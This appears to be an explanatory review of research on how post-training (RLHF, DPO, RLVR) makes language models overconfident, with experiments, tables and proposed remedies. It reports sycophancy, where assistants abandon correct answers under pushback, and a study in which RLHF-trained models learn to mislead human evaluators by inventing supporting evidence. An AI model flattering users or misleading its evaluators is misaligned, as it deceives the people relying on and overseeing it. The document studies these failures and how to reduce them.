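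Sycophancy could make the finished assistants abandon correct answers. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The five assistants in the study sometimes gave up correct answers even after stating high confidence in them, so their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they would keep an answer when challenged.

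*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) evaluates three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A preference for agreement is therefore a fault in only some of the comparisons where it appears.

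Rewarding agreement with errors might also make a model's confidence less accurate in general. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by training Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. After 750 training steps, Sahoo measured the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters on 1,000 ordinary MMLU questions.

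| Version | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| SFT on correct trivia answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with errors | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.38 against the starting model and p = 0.41 against the SFT version). Despite its title, the paper found no collapse. It reports that an effect remained after recalibration, when the sycophantic model's ECE was 0.042 and the SFT version's was 0.037, but the starting model's was higher than both, at 0.060.

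The experiment wasn't a strong test of the idea either. Qwen3-8B already corrected planted errors in two of three sampled prompts before training, and Sahoo suspects that a longer or stronger intervention would have a larger effect. The reward also added up to 0.5 for confident wording, so even a clear result would not have shown whether sycophancy was the cause. The test questions contained no suggestion from a user, so they could measure only a general change in confidence.

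### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

RLHF can make wrong answers harder to catch even when they don't sound boastful. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the work of models before and after PPO training. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

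The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from human judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because pilot evaluators had relied on a few simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

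| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first reading experiment, people chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were also more often highly confident when they accepted a wrong answer. According to their feedback, the trained model selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The trained programming model wrote less readable code and made fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

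Raters' haste can't fully explain these results, because the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit. The evaluators in the final test did, and they might have caught more errors with more time. Wen and colleagues showed that optimising for approval can raise people's trust in wrong answers. This is a different problem from a model misjudging its own accuracy, and they didn't measure the model's own confidence.

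### The same answer with a different confidence score

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, directly tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They first asked two pairs of open models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The pairs were a Llama 3 8B model before and after PPO, and a Tulu 2 7B model before and after DPO. The SFT versions used a broad range of scores, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near the top. The pattern held for commonsense, science, mathematics and other questions.

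To see whether the reward could cause this, the researchers took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models in which one response is better than the other. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each response, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The most informative comparisons were between two copies of the same response that differed only in this number. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the better response was marked low-confidence and the worse one high-confidence, the reward models rated the worse response higher much more often than they had without the added lines.

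Reward models should prefer high confidence in good answers, so the evidence of bias comes from the worse responses. But a response can be the worse of two without being false. In one of Leng and colleagues' examples, the losing response to "How do I detail a car?" is a sensible summary of washing, polishing and vacuuming, so a confidence score of 2 out of 10 would be too low. Pairs of true and false answers to factual questions would test more clearly whether reward models favour unjustified confidence.

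### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues' first remedy, calibrated reward modelling, gives the reward model extra training. Each example contains a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, both with a high score $h$ and a low score $l$. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward. It teaches the reward model to favour high confidence in preferred responses and low confidence in rejected ones. The researchers needed no new labels, but they did have to assemble examples from twelve existing datasets, leaving out pairs with only a small difference in quality where the data allowed it.

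Calibrated reward calculation leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from a response before computing the reward $\hat r$, and then adjusts the result:

$$r=\hat r+w(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5).$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, $\Delta$ is a running average of past rewards, and $w$ sets the strength of the adjustment, normally 2. When the running average is 1, a reward of 2 becomes 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. A reward of 0 becomes −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

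The table compares versions of Llama 3 8B that answered without written reasoning. Accuracy, ECE and AUROC are averages over six question sets, calculated from the published results. Arena-Hard tests responses to difficult technical requests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 | 14.6 |
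| PPO with requests for confidence | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 | 13.4 |
| Calibrated reward modelling | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 | 14.1 |
| Calibrated reward calculation | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 | 13.7 |

Ordinary PPO slightly lowered Llama's average ECE, although the paper describes it as worsening calibration. Accuracy rose along with confidence, so the gap between them did not widen. The description fits Mistral 7B better, because its ECE rose on five of the six question sets, though by less than 0.02 each time.

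The third and fourth rows provide the best evidence that the reward model's bias matters. The two versions differed only in the reward model. Both were trained on the same prompts, and a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for a confidence score. AUROC fell almost to chance with the uncorrected reward model, but was about the same as before PPO with the corrected one. ECE was also 0.084 lower with the corrected reward model.

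Even then, an AUROC of 0.556 is little help to someone deciding which answers to check. The formula for calibrated reward calculation suggests one reason. The adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so a model does best by stating full confidence when it expects an above-average reward and none when it expects a below-average one. The formula gives the model no incentive to state 70% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. Both methods also treat a good reward or a rater's preference as a substitute for correctness.

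The remedies had modest drawbacks. Increasing $w$ from 0.5 to 2 reduced ECE on commonsense questions from 0.155 to 0.046, but Llama's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.7 to 13.7. With calibrated reward modelling, requesting confidence in all single-turn prompts instead of a quarter of them lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.05 to 7.74. Combining the two methods worked no better than using one.

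A version for DPO improved discrimination more. Leng and colleagues further trained a Mistral 7B model that had already been through DPO, adding the confidence comparisons to the loss. Over the six question sets, average ECE fell from 0.395 to 0.264 and AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.609. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data lowered ECE to 0.325 but left AUROC at 0.541. Training on the extra data with ordinary DPO therefore gave about half the improvement in ECE, while the improvement in discrimination depended on the new loss.

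### People, reward models or prompts?

Human preferences are probably part of the cause, but the datasets' bias against hedging is small compared with the OpenAssistant reward model's penalty for it. The reward model had not simply learned that more confidence is better, since it scored emphatic answers far lower than plain ones, even though people relied on both about equally.

Reward models' preference for high confidence scores is a clearer sign that they add a bias of their own. According to Leng and colleagues, the usual training data rarely include prompts that ask for confidence scores or responses that give them. Raters therefore had little chance to teach a preference for "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2". The reward models must have extended something they learned from other text, perhaps the penalty for hedging or a link between self-criticism and poor answers.

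The prompt strengthens the preference for high confidence. In the main experiment, it included an instruction to rate the response's "accuracy or helpfulness", which makes a low score read like an admission that the response is poor. When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction and left only the added scores, the preference weakened but did not disappear.

These reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the bias in current ones is uncertain. A developer can measure the bias without knowing the correct answers by scoring the same response with different confidence statements attached. But deciding which of those scores is too high requires questions with known answers.

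## How optimising a reward concentrates probability on one answer

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even when the reward has no bias towards confident wording. The pre-training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right, but always giving the most likely answer maximises the reward for correctness.

The RLHF objective balances the reward $r$ against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that maximises it:

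$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more a difference in reward changes the answers' relative probabilities.

Suppose a calibrated model is often asked questions with two possible answers. It assigns a probability of 60% to the first and 40% to the second, and it cannot distinguish the questions where the first is right from those where the second is. A right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one earns nothing, so the first answer earns 3 points on average and the second earns 2. Because of this 1-point gap, training multiplies the odds in favour of the first answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

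| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the odds | Probability of the first answer | Chance that it is right | Accuracy of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 0.9999 | 0.60 | 60% |

The optimisation makes sampled answers right more often, but the model's probabilities no longer reflect the 40% chance that its most probable answer is wrong. The reward gap and $\beta$ affect this concentration only through their ratio, so if a right answer earned 1 point instead of 5, a $\beta$ one-fifth as large would produce the same probabilities.

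A reward model that accurately reflects raters' choices has a similar effect. If raters prefer the first answer in 60% of comparisons, the usual formula for pairwise preferences gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the original model also gives that answer a probability of 0.6, training raises its odds to the power $1+1/\beta$, and at $\beta=0.1$ its probability becomes 0.99. The evidence for the answer counts once in the original model and ten more times in the reward. If raters' preferences matched the model's probabilities on every question, a temperature of $1+1/\beta$ would undo the change exactly. This may partly explain why a single temperature repaired most of the miscalibration in Anthropic's early RLHF models. No single temperature can undo the change exactly if the reward gaps aren't proportional to the logarithms of the model's original odds.

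Developers want some of this concentration. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should be able to describe it, but shouldn't state it as true in half of its answers. Concentration also makes random sampling less likely to cause errors. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on science and mathematics questions, first at a temperature of 0.6 with the least likely tokens discarded, then at a temperature of 1 with all tokens kept. The base model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the instruction-tuned model's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

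The drawback is clearest where several answers are reasonable. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen3-8B on medical cases in which more than one diagnosis could fit the symptoms. When they sampled three separate replies per case, the diversity score was 0.62, where 1 means that all three differ. When they asked the same trained model to list three diagnoses in one reply, the score was 0.99. The model could still produce alternatives, but its separate replies often repeated the same diagnosis. The main comparison doesn't include separate replies from the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much diversity the training removed.

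### Why DPO's margin can keep growing

DPO's loss on a preference pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where the margin $\Delta$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to that of the rejected answer $y_l$. The slope of the loss, $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, is negative at every finite margin, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss.

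If a dataset contained many judgments of the same pair, split 60 to 40, the opposing judgments would balance at $\beta\Delta=0.41$. But if each pair appears once, with one winner, no opposing judgment of that pair limits the margin. When a model can rank every pair as the raters did, the data are separable and the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. The KL penalty behind DPO doesn't prevent this, because a preference that always goes one way implies an infinite reward gap, which outweighs the penalty at any $\beta$.

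In practice, the margin stops at a finite value because the slope shrinks. At $\beta\Delta=4$, the slope is less than 4% of its initial size. How far the margin grows therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

Huang and colleagues, in *The Alignment Paradox*, conclude from this slope that DPO drives the top token's lead over its rivals towards infinity when the model lacks the relevant fact. The slope alone doesn't establish this, because a model can also widen the margin by making the rejected answer less and less likely, without becoming more confident in any particular alternative. In their own tests, Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in the top token's lead.

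### Where the probability goes

Lowering the probability of the rejected answer can still make a model more confident, depending on where the lost probability goes. Several groups had noticed that during DPO, the probability of the preferred answer often falls along with that of the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland (2024) started from this observation in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and found that none of the various similar responses they tracked became more likely.

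Their explanation is the squeezing effect, which results from how the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. In the simplest case, one training step of size $\eta$ that penalises a token lowers that token's logit and raises the logit of every other token $i$ by $\eta p_i$, where $p_i$ is its current probability. The likeliest of these other tokens therefore gets the largest boost. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14% and 1%, and training penalises the last one. With $\eta=1$, the new probabilities are 69.2%, 20.3%, 10.2% and 0.2%. The likeliest token gains about nine percentage points, of which less than one comes from the penalised token and the rest from the two tokens that were not penalised.

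Ren and Sutherland prove for this simple case that the rejected token's probability always falls and the most likely remaining token's probability always rises. The other tokens tend to lose more probability when the distribution is already peaked and when the rejected token was already unlikely. This would explain why DPO causes more trouble when people or other models wrote the answers, since the model being trained may assign both answers in a pair a low probability, whereas rejected answers it generated itself usually start with a higher one. The preferred answer's probability also falls more after longer supervised fine-tuning, which fits the prediction about peaked distributions.

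The effect may be weaker for short factual answers. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, which lowers the logits of all other tokens by the same rule. At the first token where the two answers differ, the preceding text is identical, so the side effects of the two pushes cancel under Ren and Sutherland's formula. Any squeezing must come from later tokens, where the preceding texts differ, and a one-word answer may have few of those. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when both pushes are present. They suggest that the extra probability may go to repeated phrases, which would not necessarily make the model surer of a fact.

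Later work tries to limit the squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where lowering an answer's probability makes prediction errors grow quickly. It proposes favouring solutions whose loss stays low when the logits change slightly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which trains on new responses at every step, and defines a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

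### From preferences to exam answers

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) blame overconfidence on preference collapse, a known problem in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}>\Pr(y_w\succ y_l\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. The formula for the optimal policy predicts that probability collapses onto one answer at low $\beta$. If a model starts with no preference between two answers and 60% of raters prefer the first, the optimal policy gives the first answer a probability of 60% at $\beta=1$ and 98% at $\beta=0.1$. Xiao and colleagues argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

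To determine when a developer can repair calibration without losing accuracy, they define a target model as the most accurate one with an ECE of zero. Models less accurate than the target are in the calibratable regime, where perfect calibration is possible without losing accuracy. More accurate models are in the non-calibratable regime, where an ECE of zero is impossible by definition.

The second regime is probably not a hard limit. A model that is right 85% of the time could keep all its answers and give each one 85% confidence, which would bring its ECE to zero. The theorems allow a model to have any probability distribution, so they don't rule this out. The distinction is more useful as a description of what a particular kind of fine-tuning achieves. Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find the threshold for a real model.

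Their main remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is supervised training on the correct letters of 3,000 exam questions. A second version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raises accuracy much more. To limit the resulting overconfidence, RCFT sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin and penalises the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table shows results on 2,000 other questions from the same three datasets.

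| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy: before → CFT, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% → 64.1%, 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% → 44.8%, 60.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% → 66.1%, 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% → 65.1%, 83.0% |

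CFT had the lowest ECE for all four models and slightly improved their accuracy. ARC-Challenge is a science exam that was absent from the training data. On it, CFT clearly beat temperature scaling for Olmo and Mistral, but temperature scaling did slightly better for Llama and Vicuna. RCFT's accuracy gains of 17 to 23 points are surprisingly large for 3,000 training questions. They didn't carry over to ARC-Challenge, where RCFT was about as accurate as CFT.

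These results show that calibration can be repaired on multiple-choice questions, but they are weak evidence about what damaged it. CFT trains the letter probabilities with a proper loss, which should improve calibration whether or not preference collapse caused the damage.

### Certainty in the last layers

Huang and colleagues looked for the layer at which Mistral-7B becomes confident in a wrong answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to its intermediate activations to get a provisional next-token prediction at every layer. They compared right and wrong answers that the model gave with at least 95% confidence.

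Through the first 85% of the layers, the top token's logit was at most 0.3 above the runner-up's. The gap then grew to more than 4 within three layers. A gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. The model also settled on its final choice of token only in these late layers.

Right answers showed the same late surge, so the size of the gap did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. However, the correct token ranked first in 94.4% of the right answers but only about 4% of the wrong ones, and in more than a third of the wrong ones it ranked below fiftieth. Most of these errors were therefore not narrow choices between the correct token and one other candidate.

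The analysis shows where in the model certainty appears, but not that post-training changed where it appears. Confidence followed the same pattern across layers in the base model's rare near-certain errors, which is expected because the researchers selected every answer for its high final confidence. The logit lens can also miss information that early layers store in a form the final output step can't decode.

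If the certainty appears in late layers, comparing them with earlier ones while the model writes might expose it. Huang and colleagues tried DoLa, an existing method that does this, on Llama 3 8B Instruct. It removed only 8.3% of near-certain errors while keeping 97.1% of the correct answers.

### Putting a ceiling on the margin

Huang and colleagues instead changed the training objective. Their version of DPO stops rewarding a pair once its margin reaches a ceiling:

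$$-\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M_{\max})\big),\qquad M_{\max}=3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln|V|}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling is lower where the reference model was less certain. For example, the ceiling is 3.1 when the entropy is 2 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Above the ceiling, the slope is zero, so the pair has no further effect.

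They trained an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B for ten passes with each objective and tested it on their 22,267 factual questions.

| Passes | Near-certain errors, standard DPO | Near-certain errors, bounded DPO | Accuracy, standard and bounded | ECE, standard and bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6%, 47.6% | 0.282, 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8%, 47.5% | 0.324, 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8%, 47.6% | 0.391, 0.332 |
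| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9%, 47.6% | 0.410, 0.363 |

The largest reduction, 35.3%, came after eight passes. The reduction was 2.4% after one pass, and between 5% and 11% in three other starting models. This is expected if the ceiling matters only once margins have grown large, and it means a developer who trains briefly would gain little.

The ceiling also didn't stop overconfidence from rising overall. With bounded DPO, accuracy stayed at about 47.6% and near-certain errors declined, but ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363. The model must have become more overconfident in answers below the 95% threshold, so unlimited margins can explain only part of the problem.

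### Supervised fine-tuning also narrows the output

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't maximise a reward, but it can also concentrate probability. Yang and colleagues measured this with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy per token. At the start of a response, it could fall from 12 in a base model to 1.2 in the tuned version.

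In a comparison of checkpoints from OLMo 2, an open model family, on a story-writing task, SFT reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a separate open training pipeline, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. An iterative form of DPO, which kept collecting preferences on the model's latest outputs, avoided some of this reduction.

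A model that produces a narrower range of stories is not necessarily overconfident, because a story has no single right continuation. Some of the narrowing may only be in style. Yang and colleagues had a small instruction-tuned model supply occasional words to a much larger base model wherever the base model was uncertain. The base model's branching factor also fell, although its weights had not changed. Most of the supplied words came near the start of the response. An assistant's usual opening can therefore lead into text that was already predictable under the base model, so SFT could reduce the variety of wording without making the model more confident about facts.

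## How right-or-wrong scoring teaches models to guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. Suppose a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 5% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues showed in a 2025 preprint that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, however unsure the model is. If two models know the same facts and only one guesses when unsure, that model will score higher.

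The theorem about pre-training explains why base models produce falsehoods, and the scoring argument offers a reason why later training fails to remove them.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

A test can change this incentive by deducting $L$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects $p-(1-p)L$ points from answering and none from abstaining. Answering pays when

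$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make it pay only above a chosen confidence threshold $t$, one sets the right-hand side equal to $t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. (The preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would set the threshold at 67%.) With a penalty of 3, if a model has an 80% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is $-0.2$ points, so it should abstain. A test can create the same incentive without deductions by awarding $t$ points for abstaining, where $t$ is the threshold.

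The table applies these penalties to a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model given 100 questions. The model is 95% sure of each answer on 40 questions, 60% sure on 30 and 10% sure on the other 30.

| When the model answers | Right, wrong, declined | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 59, 41, 0 | 59 | 18 | −64 | −310 |
| When at least 60% sure | 56, 14, 30 | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
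| When 95% sure | 38, 2, 60 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, answering every question scores three points higher than the second policy but produces 27 more false answers. The model's knowledge and calibration are the same in every row, so a developer could fix calibration completely and still have a model that guesses.

The best policy also depends on the penalty for wrong answers, so a model that doesn't know the penalty may choose the wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that the right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity. They therefore propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A model can then guess when guessing is worthwhile under the rule and abstain when it isn't. Students do the same in exams with an announced deduction for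 wrong answers, such as India's JEE engineering entrance exam and, formerly, the American SAT.

### What benchmarks reward

In a short review of ten popular benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's changes to a program pass automatic checks. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses from 1 to 10, but its marking guide suggests that saying "I don't know" may still score below a "fair" response containing false statements. Language-model graders can also mistake a plausible wrong answer for a right one, which further rewards guessing.

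Kalai and colleagues argue that a few separate hallucination benchmarks can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They want the established benchmarks to add explicit penalties for wrong answers.

The 2026 *Nature* version of the paper includes an experiment on whether this would change which methods developers adopt. Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, all four models gave fewer wrong answers with this method but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points.

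At zero penalty, the rule forbids abstaining, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers. The improvement there shows the benefit of a second attempt rather than abstention. The results with penalties are more relevant, and they support the modest conclusion that a developer who wanted a high score would have a reason to adopt the method.

### When the score is the training signal

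Benchmarks influence a model only through its developer's choices, but RLVR uses the same kind of scoring to change the model's weights. GRPO, which compares several sampled responses to the same question, computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

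Suppose that two of eight responses are right, three are wrong and three say "I don't know". Only the right ones earn a point, so the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73, while each wrong answer and each abstention has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore discourages abstaining as strongly as it discourages errors, and abstention becomes less likely on questions where guessing sometimes works. If none of the eight responses is right, every advantage is zero, so questions the model never guesses correctly don't make it more likely to abstain again.

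In experiments by Kang and colleagues, changing the reward for abstaining determined whether their model guessed on unfamiliar questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) looked for this effect in ordinary training on mathematics in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They call the loss of a model's ability to decline questions that have no answer the "hallucination tax".

Researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems so that they could no longer be solved, for example by deleting a condition. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The rewritten version leaves out "starting with 1", so many answers are possible. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

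Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 problems and told them in every question to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Standard training reduced refusals of unanswerable questions in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The model was already answering most of these problems before training, so reinforcement learning worsened an existing weakness.

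They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the model a point for declining to answer them. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for standard training and the second is for training that included the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems | Declined altered competition problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
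|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

The change worked well in the three larger models. The smallest learned to decline only when unanswerable problems made up at least 30% of the data. Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is fair for MATH-500 but less so for the AMC contest, where it reached ten points. (The AMC test has only 40 problems, though the researchers averaged eight runs.)

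The three larger models also declined 70% to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored just as well. A fair test would also include trivia questions that the model can answer.

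Their reward also keeps part of the original incentive to guess. "I don't know" still gets no reward on a problem that has an answer, even if the model can't solve it. Declining has a higher expected reward than guessing only when the problem is more likely to be defective than the model is to solve it. This teaches a model to spot faulty questions. If a question about an obscure person is clearly sound, the model still does better by guessing, even with a 2% chance of being right.

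### Confidence rises with the reward

RLVR can also make models more confident in their guesses. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME exam. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance in confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so nearly every answer had almost the same confidence.

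Accuracy rose too, which can lower ECE even while a model remains far too overconfident in its wrong answers. Ma and colleagues therefore measured positive calibration error, which adds up the gap between confidence and accuracy only in the bins where confidence is higher. GRPO raised this error from 0.312 to 0.362, so the model was already badly overconfident and became somewhat more so. The size of the increase is uncertain because the exam has only 30 problems, although the researchers sampled eight solutions to each.

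A reward for correctness is highest when a model puts all its probability on correct solutions. That certainty is justified on training problems the model has learned to solve, but Ma and colleagues argue that it carries over to similar-looking problems the model gets wrong. They also claim that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct solution. However, spreading it over several correct solutions would earn the same reward.

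Earlier methods tried to prevent overconfidence by adding a calibration term to the reward. On AIME 2024, two of them improved calibration but were less accurate than plain GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. Let $R$ be 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, $\phi$ the confidence attached to a solution, $c$ the model's average confidence and $\ell$ the calibration loss. They measure how far the direction that improves accuracy agrees with the one that improves calibration, and obtain

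$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi).$$

For an overconfident model, more confidence increases the loss, so the first factor is negative. If correct solutions tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive. The product is then negative, so a step that improves accuracy makes calibration worse.

This calculation treats accuracy, which confidence should match, as fixed, even though the same step raises it. If $\ell$ is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, the term this leaves out has the opposite sign and is at least as large as the term it keeps, so including both removes the conflict. The measured loss of accuracy is better evidence of a tradeoff than the proof.

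One proposed remedy, DCPO, has the model write a solution and then state its confidence as a number. The solution's tokens receive a reward for correctness, and the confidence tokens receive a separate reward for calibration, so the calibration reward can't discourage correct reasoning. The target for the stated confidence combines whether this solution was right with the share of solutions in the whole group that were right, which is a steadier guide to the problem's difficulty. Over five mathematics tests, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and reached an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 before training. Because the solution is still rewarded on a right-or-wrong basis, the model has no more reason to abstain than before, but its stated confidence gives readers a better warning when it guesses.

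### Guessing by deployed models

OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, drew attention to the problem in deployed systems. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on them as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than models that don't reason before answering. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered almost every question on SimpleQA and got more than three quarters wrong.

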